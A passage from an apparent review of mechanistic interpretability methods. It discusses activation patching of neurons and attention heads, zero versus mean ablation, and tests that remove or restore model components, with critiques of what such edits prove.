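where $\delta_i$ is the difference in the neuron's activation $a_i$ between the prompts. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the change of city and affects the answer. Copying the differences for top-scoring neurons in one layer raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%, with a single neuron responsible for most of the predicted effect. With neurons from several layers, the answer changed in 9 of 12 runs. Random neurons had almost no effect.

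The top-scoring neurons were active on slightly more tokens than average (12.1% against 9.5%), so sparsity doesn't explain why they were useful. The ranking uses the gradient of the same output that the experiment measures, so it would select influential neurons even if none of them had a clear meaning. Random neurons are also a weak control. Most of the detailed tests used one pair of prompts and give little information about side effects.

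Together with the earlier Llama experiment on state capitals, this is reasonable evidence that targeted edits don't require sparse activations. But the method requires a known target and a contrasting prompt. Sparse units with reliable descriptions could be more useful when nobody knows in advance which behaviour to look for. A fair comparison would make the same edit with this method and with sparse units, with equal effect on the target, and measure what else changed.

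### What an on/off edit proves

Removing a component can mean setting its output to zero or to its average, and the two methods test different things. For example, a neuron that is always on might have an average output of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations from its average and removes a constant that later layers may depend on. Setting it to 2 removes only the variation, which carries information about the input. If zeroing does damage and averaging doesn't, the model was relying on the neuron's constant output rather than its variation.

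Replacing an activation with its average is less suitable for a near-binary neuron. If the neuron's activation is 2 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes. Using the neuron's activation from another input avoids this, because the replacement is always a real "off" or "on" value.

Removing one head at a time can miss two heads that supply the same information, because each can back up the other. Causal head gating handles this better because it fits the gates for all heads together, but it may keep either of the two, which may be one reason its results vary between runs.

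It is useful to test a component by restoring it as well as by removing it. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used both tests to select heads, on artificial prompts that varied only in the number and order of two symbols. They then asked the model, in ordinary language, which of two states more reports supported. Removing eight of the selected heads lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also tests both directions, using learned masks to select 3% to 4% of a model's heads. Patching those heads can make the model report an injected signal that isn't there or fail to report one that is.

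Removal and restoration together don't show what a component represents. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke (2026; not the Quirke who worked on binary sparse coders) studied a head in Qwen2.5 7B that matters for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing a group of five heads that includes it harmed this task far more than other tasks, and restoring the head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. Its activations also contained readable information about the task.

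Quirke tested whether the head signals which operation to perform by copying its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the copied activations came from a prompt with the same operation as the target, so the head seemed to carry general information about the prompt instead. None of the heads tested this way transferred an operation cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and it might miss information spread over several components.

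Edits can also push a model into states that never occur in normal use. For example, *Sparse Transformer* sets the hunger neuron to a negative value, which a ReLU can't produce. This is easier to avoid with a near-binary unit, because both of its levels occur in normal use. But turning on a "Texas" feature in the middle of a recipe, even at its normal value, may still create a combination that never occurred in training.

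A component can also track a state without causing it. Neuron 2123 in GPT-2 small may be an example. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes it as indicating which of two processing paths is active, and Balogh found that removing it or forcing it on hardly changed the model's predictions. This could be because the neuron only indicates the path, or because other neurons compensate when it is changed. A better test would be to switch all eight neurons in the proposed group to their pattern for the other path, on the same text. The group would have a causal role if this changed the MLP's output as it normally changes between the two paths, and switching eight other neurons with similar firing rates and output weights did not.
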